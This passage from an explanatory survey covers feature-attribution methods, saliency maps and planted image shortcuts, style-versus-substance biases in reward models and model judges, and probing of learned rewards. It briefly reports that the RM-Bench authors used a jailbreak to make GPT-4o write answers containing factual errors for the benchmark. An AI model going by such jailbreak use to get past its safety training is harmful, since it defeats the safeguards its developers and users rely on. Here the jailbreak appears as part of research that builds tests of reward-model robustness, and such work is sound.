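Some of the unreliability has a mathematical explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others.

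The difficulty arises in a model f with a single feature x, which is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Every complete method must give x a score of f(1) − f(0), regardless of f's values between 0 and 1.

| Model f(x) | Score | Change in output when x falls from 1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 0 |
| x | 1 | −0.1 |
| max(x, 1 − x) | 0 | −0.1 |

The first two models have the same score, but only the second responds to a small change in x. The third responds as much as the second, but its score is zero.

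Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any image and any feature, under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user asks about, and the architecture must be flexible enough to represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. Suppose a user decides from the score alone whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of flagging a model that is, and specificity the worst-case probability of clearing one that isn't. Then

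specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem describes the worst case among all models the architecture can represent, so trained networks might behave better. But in experiments on three image datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did no better on images, so completeness and linearity can't be the only causes. The experiments changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, so they didn't test whether a whole tag matters.

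The theorem leaves several options open. The gradient answers questions about sufficiently small changes reliably, and most methods work for linear models. A user can also query the model directly. Suppose a model's output can change at most L times as fast as a feature, and the user wants to detect an output change of ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials, the probability of detecting the dependence is at least

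1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

with no false alarms. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give 92%. Ten pixels that can vary independently need roughly 20,000 trials, according to Bilodeau and colleagues. An experimenter who already suspects a particular watermark needs far fewer, because it is enough to compare the outputs with and without it.

### Planted shortcuts since 2025

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which every automobile training image had a 5-by-5-pixel white marker in the corner and the cat images had none. The model scored 98.0% on the marked test set and 63.0% on clean images. On marked images, the highest point of a gradient-based saliency map fell on the marker 96% of the time, and the highest point of a Grad-CAM map did so 100% of the time. On clean images, the highest point still fell on the empty corner 56% of the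 time for the gradient-based map and 92% for Grad-CAM.

A saliency map can therefore sometimes point to a cue that is absent, perhaps because the model treats an empty corner as evidence for "cat", but it doesn't do so reliably. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model had learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch, and Grad-CAM didn't reveal this shortcut when applied to a misclassified image without the patch. Tracing the prediction back to the training images and mapping the influential pixels there revealed the shortcut.

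A map may also reveal a shortcut without measuring its strength. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* planted a watermark in varying shares of zebra photographs and ranked it among 12 image segments by average relevance. When a quarter of the photographs had the watermark, its rank was already about 2.3, but its effect on accuracy was only 3.6 points. As the share rose further, the effect grew to 50 points, but the rank improved only to 1.5.

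Concept-based explanations can rate real concepts as more important when a classifier relies on them less. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the share of training images with a shortcut from 0% to 100%. As a classifier comes to depend on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and the importance of real concepts should fall too. But for one method, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, the correlation between clean accuracy and concept importance was −0.84 on photographs of faces, mainly because the importance scores rose sharply when every training image had the shortcut.

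*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heat maps from medical vision-language models and ordinary classifiers on chest X-rays. It checked whether the maps overlapped the marked abnormality more than they overlapped shifted or random boxes, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every medical vision-language model failed at least one check, while the ordinary classifiers, which were trained on chest X-rays, passed all three. These failures are a reason not to assume that results for image classifiers apply to vision-language models. The study planted no cue, so it doesn't measure how often heat maps reveal shortcuts.

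### When a map is useful evidence

Saliency maps are most useful when the cue is visible and confined to one region, and when the user has a specific hypothesis. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for an image that contains the suspected cue and for the class that the cue accompanies. A map of an untagged X-ray, or for another age group, could easily fail to reveal that the model relies on a hospital tag.

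Because of the false alarms, the user should also compute the same map for a model that is known not to use the cue. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues make this comparison systematically in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025). To test whether a diagnostic model uses features related to a patient's sex, they train a second model on data balanced by sex and a third to predict sex. They rank image regions by importance for each model over a whole test set, then check statistically whether the first model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced model's does. The method can work even when people can't see the cue, but someone has to specify the attribute first. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that combining maps over a dataset can hide a cue whose position varies.

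The comparison is still correlational, so the last step is to change the cue and measure the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on the X-rays. If the output doesn't change, the model probably didn't rely on the highlighted cue, or another cue was enough to support the same decision.

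## Setting style against substance in reward models and model judges

Changing a cue and measuring the output is as useful for text as for X-rays. In tests of reward models, the cue is usually style, such as an answer's length, formatting and tone. The intended feature is substance, which is whether the answer is correct or, for a harmful request, refuses. A conflict test compares a correct, plain answer with a wrong but more elaborate one, and a removal test rewrites an answer to change a single attribute.

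### Correct and plain against wrong and polished

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest text counterpart to cue-conflict images. Many earlier benchmarks took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote almost all the answers, both right and wrong.

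For 129 chat prompts, the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For 529 maths problems and 228 programming problems, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For 441 safety prompts, the right answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it only sounds harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

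Each answer comes in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three conditions.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
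| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The wrong answer always has the more elaborate style in the Hard condition, the right answer does in the Easy condition, and the styles match in the Normal condition. A reward model is correct when it gives the right answer the higher score, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

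Substance can have little effect on a reward model's score. In one example, a model called URM gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

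### Scores on RM-Bench

A simple model helps to compare the conditions. Let m be the average advantage that a reward model gives to the right answer, and b the advantage it gives to the more elaborate style. Suppose that

accuracy = σ(m + b) on Easy, σ(m) on Normal, and σ(m − b) on Hard.

With logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the Easy and Hard scores then determine both quantities:

m = [logit(Easy) + logit(Hard)] / 2 and b = [logit(Easy) − logit(Hard)] / 2.

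Accuracy on Hard is below 50% exactly when style outweighs correctness (b > m). For the Skywork reward model, b is 1.11 and m is 0.98.

The table gives accuracy in per cent and the ratio b/m. Liu and colleagues tested the first three models, and *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the other four. The two RewardBench 2 models date from 2025 and come from the developers of the benchmark of that name. One started from a base language model and the other from a version trained to follow instructions.

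| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | b/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.71 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −0.46 |
| RewardBench 2 model, from base | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 0.96 |
| RewardBench 2 model, from instruct | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 | 1.25 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 1.76 |
| GRM Gemma 2B | 87.6 | 68.2 | 39.1 | 1.59 |

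The model is crude, but the value of m predicts the Normal score to within four points in every row. Of the 20 models with the best overall scores in 2024, 13 scored below 50% on Hard, and the newer models don't show a clear improvement. The RewardBench 2 model that started from an instruction-following model is the best in the table at recognising the right answer when styles match (Normal), but it scores only 43.8% on Hard. Most of these models are small, and larger ones may do better, though Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, still scores 15 points lower on Hard than on Normal.

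SOLAR shows the opposite pattern and does better when the right answer is the plainer one. It is a chat model, and its reward comes from the probabilities it assigns to each answer, usually compared with those of a reference model. If no reference model is available, the reward is simply

r(x, y) = log π(y | x),

the log probability of the answer y. Every additional word adds a negative term to this sum, so the formula itself favours short answers. Whether this explains SOLAR's scores is uncertain, but it does mean that a length effect can come from the way an evaluator computes its score as well as from its training data.

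### What a score below 50% can mean

A reward model can fail the Hard comparisons because style affects it strongly or because it barely detects the error. Skywork scored 28.4% on Hard maths and 30.7% on Hard programming problems. Its overall score weights the four domains equally, so it must have averaged about 64% on chat and safety. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores for right and wrong answers were clearly separated on safety prompts but overlapped heavily on maths and programming. An evaluator that can't follow a proof has to judge it mostly by style, just as a network has to rely mostly on texture when the repainting has made a keyboard unrecognisable.

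RM-Bench handles this problem better than the cue-conflict images do, because its Normal condition measures how well a model detects substance when style doesn't help. The cue-conflict shape bias of 22% doesn't include a similar measurement for shape.

However, the strength of the style cue varies between domains. For chat prompts, the correct answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) in the concise version and 351 in the detailed one. For programming, the averages are 503 and 628. The concise versions are also summaries, so they contain less information. A reader could reasonably prefer a long chat answer with one mistake to a short one with none, but would have little reason to prefer a long maths solution with the wrong result to a short correct one.

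RM-Bench also doesn't cleanly separate formatting from length, so it measures the combined effect of length, formatting and detail. GPT-4o was supposed to remove only the Markdown from the detailed answers, but the right answers to safety prompts shrank from 385 tokens to 172, which is probably more than removing the symbols alone would explain.

Adding a small cue to an existing answer gives a narrower test. Sun and colleagues inserted minor politeness markers into the answers that should lose, and Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

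### Rewriting an answer twice

The obvious way to find out whether a reward model favours long answers is to compare its average scores for the long and short answers in a dataset. But if the long answers also tend to be more accurate, the difference combines the two effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead define the effect of an attribute as

effect = average of [R(answer with the attribute) − R(same answer without it)],

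where R is the reward and everything else about the answer stays the same. Since ordinary datasets rarely contain such pairs, they asked GPT-4o to change one attribute and nothing else. It often changed other things too. In particular, it corrected typing errors that nobody had asked it to correct.

Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. They tested this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table follows one such review.

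| Version | First word | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | Great | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | It | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would imply a large penalty for starting with a vowel, but comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

The algebra is short. Let a be the true effect of the attribute, and g₀, g₁ and g₂ the contributions of everything else the rewriting can change, in the original, the first rewrite and the second. For an original that has the attribute,

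one rewrite: a + g₀ − g₁

two rewrites: a + g₂ − g₁.

The unwanted terms in the second line cancel on average if the side effects of rewriting have the same distribution in both directions and add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. As Reber and colleagues added typing errors to more words, the estimates from the dataset comparison and the single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to it.

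This is the text equivalent of suppressing a feature in an image, with a control that most image experiments lack. Burgert and colleagues could copy the seams of a shuffled photograph onto an intact one, but a blurred photograph can't be made sharp again. RATE also measures a different outcome, the change in score, whether or not that change reverses any ranking.

### Whether length bias is an artefact

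Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found much larger effects for length with the dataset comparison than with the double rewrite. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

That criticism of dataset comparisons is fair, but the first assumption is doubtful for length. Shortening an answer discards details, and lengthening it again requires the rewriter to invent new ones. If the new details are padding, the reward may fall because the answer is worse, which would make the estimated effect of length too small. The estimate measures the effect of length that GPT-4o adds on request, which may differ from the effect of length in an answer whose author had more to say.

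A reward model can also score poorly on RM-Bench's Hard condition even if style has a small average effect, because the result depends on the size of that effect relative to the effect of correctness. In the Schrödinger example, the right and wrong sentences were only 0.01 apart, so even a slight preference for length could reverse their order.

Both studies include FsfairX and a later model, OffsetBias-RM, which was designed to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases, including a preference for length. OffsetBias-RM has the higher Hard score (50.2% against 43.3%), but the double rewrite suggests that its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that it may penalise complex answers. Both results can hold because the Hard condition also varies formatting and detail.

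### Style cues in a benchmark's own answers

A reward model can learn a style shortcut only from data in which style predicts the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for such patterns. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the response has more than 300 words", writing each as a line of code that returns true or false. A program then tests whether each pattern occurs with one label more often than chance would explain, and repeats the test on held-out examples.

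They measure the association with the odds ratio,

odds ratio = (odds of the label with the pattern) / (odds of the label without it).

They applied the search to RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on six kinds of task. The benchmark counts "chosen" answers as better than "rejected" ones. The last column of the table follows from the odds ratio and the column before it.

| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Label | Odds ratio | Share with label, pattern present (%) | Share with label, pattern absent (%) |
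|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82 | 42 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81 | 41 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89 | 24 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86 | 21 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.83 | 47 | 24 |

Length and formatting are the main patterns in the Focus subset, and apologetic refusals are the main pattern in Safety. The largest odds ratio, 161, is for refusal phrases in answers to requests for personal information, although the paper's text attributes it to apologetic refusals in general. None of the 95 candidate patterns was statistically significant in the subset on following precise instructions.

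Ravuru and Srivastava present this as recovering known reward-model biases, but they tested no reward model on these data. Long, formatted answers in Focus are mostly rejected, so a reward model that favoured them would lose points there, but one that preferred headings would gain points on Factuality. An overall benchmark score can hide both effects.

Their own experiments show why a correlation in the data is not enough to establish that a model uses it. They searched a dataset in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found ten patterns that correlated with the label. They then edited out each pattern, keeping the correct label the same, to test whether two trained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, used it. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, had no significant effect on either model,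 but that test had only 27 pairs of examples and could easily have missed an effect.

Film reviews gave a different result. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" strongly predicted the label, but removing them while preserving the opinion changed BERT's output by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that such words express what the task is meant to measure. The same could be true of apologies in the Safety subset, since refusing is often the right answer there. To separate the apology's effect from the refusal's, an experimenter would have to delete "sorry", keep the refusal, and see whether the reward falls.

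### Language models as judges

A model judge usually takes the prompt and both answers together as input and outputs which answer is better. One answer has to come first, so the judge can use their order as a cue, which an ordinary reward model can't do.

Swapping the answers measures the effect of position. Let d be the judge's preference for answer A and p its preference for whichever answer comes first:

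P(A wins when first) = σ(d + p)

P(A wins when second) = σ(d − p).

If A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, then the advantage of coming first (p = 0.90) is nearly twice the difference between the answers (d = 0.49). Position is also the easiest style cue to classify, since no rater wants an answer to win because of where it appeared.

The tests of length and formatting used on reward models also apply to model judges with little change. Running RM-Bench's nine comparisons in both orders would take 18 verdicts per prompt and separate the effects of correctness, style and position. Reber and colleagues note that their method extends easily to evaluators that compare two answers.

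The scores are harder to apply to model judges. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges followed surface features such as length more than factual accuracy, but their scores come from reward models and from the probabilities of chat models. A judge that works through a maths solution before giving its verdict might catch an error that a model giving only a score would miss, so its preference for style has to be measured separately. JudgeBench, which *AdaJudge* (2026) describes as a test of judges on objective correctness, covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. A wrong verdict in such a test could come from a preference for style or from not knowing the answer. The Normal and Hard conditions distinguish these two causes.

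Judges may also favour text from models related to them. Partly for this reason, Ravuru and Srivastava used models from different families to write their edited examples and to check them.

### How far the comparison with texture goes

Style, like texture, is easy to detect and correlates with the label. A program can count words or bullet points without understanding the answer, much as a network can recognise fur from a small patch. Sun and colleagues found that the internal features responding most consistently to Markdown were concentrated in layers 1 to 3 of reward models based on Llama. This is consistent with style being a simple signal that the model detects early, but they searched only layers 0 to 9 because their method for reading the features worked poorly in later layers.

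The comparison between style and background is weaker because length can be part of a good answer, while grass is never part of a cow. Someone who asks for a detailed explanation wants a longer reply than someone who asks for a date, and many people want a polite reply. Calling length or tone spurious therefore requires an argument about what the evaluator should reward, not just a correlation.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the intent of the prompt from "artifacts" that don't depend on the prompt, such as excessive length and an overly agreeable tone. This works for padding that would appear whatever the question was, but not for length that the user requested. The paper's measure of how well an answer matches the prompt also works poorly on refusals, which can look off-topic even when they are right.

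For maths and programming, RM-Bench avoids much of the difficulty because an automatic check determines which answer is correct. If a reward model scores a wrong solution higher because it has headings, that is an error even if its raters liked headings. When both answers are correct, scoring the longer one higher may be legitimate.

A reward model that prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain right one has learned a shortcut if careful raters would choose the right answer, but if human raters would also choose the wrong one, the model has learned their choices accurately and the labels are at fault. Human scores on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons would help to tell these cases apart, but RM-Bench compares reward models with random guessing. Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues, by contrast, showed people the same altered pictures as the networks.

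The image research offers a hypothesis for text evaluators, that an easy cue correlated with the label may override a harder one, and experimental designs for testing it. The texture findings are not evidence about these evaluators, because they depended on photographs, training crops and ways of combining cues that have no direct equivalent in a reward model.

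## Saliency maps and minimal inputs applied to reward models

RM-Bench and RATE test cues that researchers already suspect, such as length and formatting, while saliency maps and minimal inputs might reveal unsuspected ones. Some of the clearest experiments use simple games, because the experimenter knows the correct reward and can edit the screen.

### Maps of learned rewards in games

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict rewards in small grid worlds and Atari games. The networks learned from the true rewards, which should have been easier than learning from human comparisons.

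In one grid world, an agent has to reach a goal block that appears at random in one of two corners. It gets a reward of 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The reward network R(s, s′) receives an image of the grid before a move (s) and one after it (s′). When the agent covers the goal, the goal disappears from s′, so the game's code looks up the goal's position in s. But the gradient of the learned reward was far larger for the pixels of s′ than for those of s. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned the simpler rule of outputting 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 if none is.

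They tested this guess on transitions that they made by hand.

| Transition | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals added | 1 | Large negative number |

The first two rows confirm the guess. The last row shows that the rule was incomplete, since extra goals pushed the output well below zero. The map could not have revealed this because it displayed only the gradient's size, not its direction.

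For the Atari games, the researchers used occlusion, blurring one region of the screen at a time. The ball mattered most in Breakout, where the player bounces it against a wall of bricks, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest, a submarine game. Seaquest updates the displayed score at the same moment it gives the reward, so the network can predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels, without reading the digits. Breakout updates its display one step after the reward. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network still gave correct outputs, but the Seaquest network's outputs became much noisier.

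Michaud and colleagues recommend saliency maps for forming hypotheses because they give a quick overview. They recommend hand-made inputs for testing those hypotheses. They also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and other methods, but these performed poorly in these games.

### When a wrong reward still trains a good policy

The grid-world network had learned the wrong rule, but the error did not always matter. In a new version with goals in both corners, it output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Policies trained on these outputs did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because the learned reward was still higher for reaching a goal than for not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues describe a world in which the network would fail badly because touching some object deletes every goal. The learned reward would lead the agent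 to that object, and the agent would then receive no true reward.

The Atari results are similar. The table compares the true scores of policies trained on the true reward with those of policies trained on a learned reward. All the learned rewards came from training with the score displayed.

| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as share of true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39 |
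| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1746 | 712 | 41 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58 |

The Seaquest network's reward was still usable for training after the cue it used most was removed. It even did better relative to the true reward, but the paper gives no variation between runs, so this difference may be noise. A saliency map or a noisy output is therefore a poor guide to how a policy will behave.

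Part of the reason is mathematical. For any function Φ of the state, one can replace the reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. When an agent adds up its discounted rewards over an episode, each +Φ term cancels the −Φ term of the next step. Only −Φ of the starting state remains (if Φ is zero at the end), and the agent can't change that. The best policy is therefore the same for R′ as for R. If Φ happened to measure the brightness of the score display, a saliency map of R′ could highlight the display even though it had no effect on the best policy.

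### Testing claims that researchers drew from maps

Researchers have used saliency maps more often on game-playing agents than on reward functions. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about such agents from 11 papers. Forty of the claims used a map to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims with versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score. One claim was that Breakout agents learn to aim at a "tunnel", a gap in the bricks. The map highlighted the tunnel, but the highlighting weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. This tests the map, not the agent's aim, but an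 agent with a general concept of a tunnel should respond similarly wherever the tunnel is.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts but hardly changed the score's saliency. The map correctly indicated that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it. There was little support for the third claim, that enemies became more salient as they approached. In ordinary play, the correlations between distance and saliency were weak and differed in sign from enemy to enemy. When the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on saliency.

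Comparing whole sequences of actions avoids some of these problems. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) studied a reward function learned from demonstrations in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a fire. The researchers' program takes part of an agent's path, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and shows the average reward for each. A user can then infer what the reward function favours, much as they might by comparing two answers to the same prompt.

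To measure how informative these pairs were, Wehner and colleagues trained a second network on 800 of them and had it predict the rewards of new paths. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at most, which accounts for at most 36% of the variation. Pairs with a large difference in reward tended to be the most useful. The study used one reward function and no human participants, so it doesn't establish that people would learn as much from the pairs.

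### Reducing a question to one word

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, the text method most similar to the SIS search. As in occlusion, a word's importance is how much the model's confidence drops when the word is removed. The method repeatedly deletes the least important word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. Unlike the SIS search, it deletes words instead of masking them, and it preserves the answer instead of a set level of confidence.

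Feng and colleagues applied it to models that answered questions about a paragraph, answered questions about a picture, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence. On average, 2.3 words of either kind of question, or 1.5 words of the second sentence, were enough for the model to keep its answer. In one case, the paragraph described how Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money, and the question asked what he spent it on. The program reduced the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same correct answer, while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

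People could not answer reliably from the reduced inputs. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on the picture questions from 76% to 41%. They also showed little preference between the reduced inputs and inputs with words removed at random. But their accuracy hardly changed for sentence pairs whose correct label was "neutral" (55% to 53%), perhaps because a meaningless fragment neither follows from a sentence nor contradicts it.

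One paragraph named the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question asked where the Broncos had practised. "Broncos" was the least important word by the gradient estimate, so the program deleted it first. Without that word the question has no definite answer, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues rightly blame the model and not the importance score, which was correctly low because the model was not using the team's name. In another example, deleting a single word moved another word from most important to least important.

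They attribute these results to overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data. Further training to lower the models' confidence on reduced inputs left accuracy almost unchanged and raised the average length of a reduced question about a paragraph from 2.3 to 5.0 words. This training directly penalised confidence on short fragments, so the longer questions don't prove that the models had begun to use better evidence.

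### Defining sufficiency for a pair of answers

Input reduction stops when the predicted label changes, but a reward model outputs a score instead of a label, and that score has no natural threshold. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the same prompt and the same set of one-word answers. The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6.

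A separate threshold for each model would not solve the problem, because the term c(x) is arbitrary and depends on the prompt. It could put a fully masked answer above the threshold for one prompt and a complete, correct answer below it for another.

Sufficiency should therefore apply to the ranking of two answers. Let y₁ be the answer that the model prefers and y₂ the other one. Choose a set S of words from both answers, mask all the rest, and call the results y₁ˢ and y₂ˢ. Then S is sufficient for the ranking if

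σ(r(x, y₁ˢ) − r(x, y₂ˢ)) ≥ τ,

with τ above 0.5. A minimal S is the counterpart of an SIS, and the term c(x) cancels. If a model's score differences don't correspond to probabilities, an experimenter can simply require that the preferred answer stay ahead.

For example, suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The correct response is "Canberra. Happy to help!" and the incorrect one is "Sydney." A hypothetical reward model adds 2 points for "Canberra", 0.5 for "Sydney", 2 for "Happy to help!" and nothing for masked words.

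| Words left visible | Right answer's score | Wrong answer's score | P(right answer preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | c + 4 | c + 0.5 | 0.971 |
| "Canberra" | c + 2 | c | 0.881 |
| "Happy to help!" | c + 2 | c | 0.881 |
| "Sydney" | c | c + 0.5 | 0.378 |

At τ = 0.8, "Canberra" and "Happy to help!" are each sufficient. The friendly phrase can determine the ranking without the fact, which is a reason to suspect a shortcut. Moving the phrase to the wrong answer tests whether it can also override the fact. The scores are then c + 2 for "Canberra." and c + 2.5 for "Sydney. Happy to help!", so the model prefers the wrong answer with probability 0.622.

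Masking can leave an answer's length visible. If a blank marker replaces each hidden word, a reward model that scores longer answers higher may still prefer the longer one when every word is hidden. Deleting the words avoids this but changes the length. The experimenter should therefore first compare the two answers with every word masked. If the ranking stays the same, no particular words are needed to explain it.

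Saliency maps need a similar adjustment. The gradient of a score with respect to the words of the answer doesn't involve c(x), but the gradient with respect to the prompt does. A map of the prompt could therefore highlight words that raise or lower every answer's score equally. Mapping the difference between two answers' scores removes this effect.

### Ranking every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues avoided having to choose a threshold by ranking answers to the same prompt. They tested ten models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top 20 on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a complete answer, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. There were about 256,000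 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Scoring every token guarantees finding the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, which a sample of ordinary answers might miss.

Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

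To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's correlation,

K = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, this means that two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, while a model and the users agreed on about 65%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.

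Some disagreement between the users and the models is expected, because the users were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question. The models' disagreement with one another about the same text is harder to explain. A developer who replaces one high-ranking reward model with another may change the preferences the policy learns.

Users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of groups appear unusually often among the rejected answers in training data about harmful content. A reward model could then use the name as a proxy for harm. When they searched one model for low-scoring short answers, the name of a religious group turned up for both "greatest thing" and "worst thing". This suggests that the model penalizes any mention of the group, whatever the question. They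 did not check the preference data, so the origin of the penalty is uncertain.

### Framing and word frequency

Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, and compared the models' scores for each word with published ratings of how positive or negative it is. For "best", scores changed more steeply with the rating among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. For "worst", they changed more steeply among negative words on average, but in only five models individually. The researchers liken this pattern to framing effects in people, who pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad ones when rejecting it.

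The term c(x) doesn't affect these slopes, because it adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt. It does affect another of their observations, that the highest-scoring answers to "worst" generally scored lower than those to "best". That difference could come entirely from c(x).

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common in English, so the researchers adjusted for each word's positivity rating. After the adjustment, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". For the positive prompts, the adjustment greatly weakens the evidence that reward models favour words just for being common.

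One-token answers are unusual inputs for a reward model, just as a few pixels on a blank background are for an image classifier. A model's preference for "freedom" over "love" may have little effect on how it scores a page of advice. But Christian and colleagues found some similar patterns in longer answers, and some learned evaluators give high scores to text with almost no content.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

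In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some of these preferences to the language models the reward models started from. They used 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (such as "success") or "communion" (such as "friends"). For positive prompts, reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those based on Gemma did.

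These reward models had been trained differently, so the researchers also trained two of their own, one from a Llama model and one from a Gemma model, with the same data and settings. With 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. In their experiments, the gap largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

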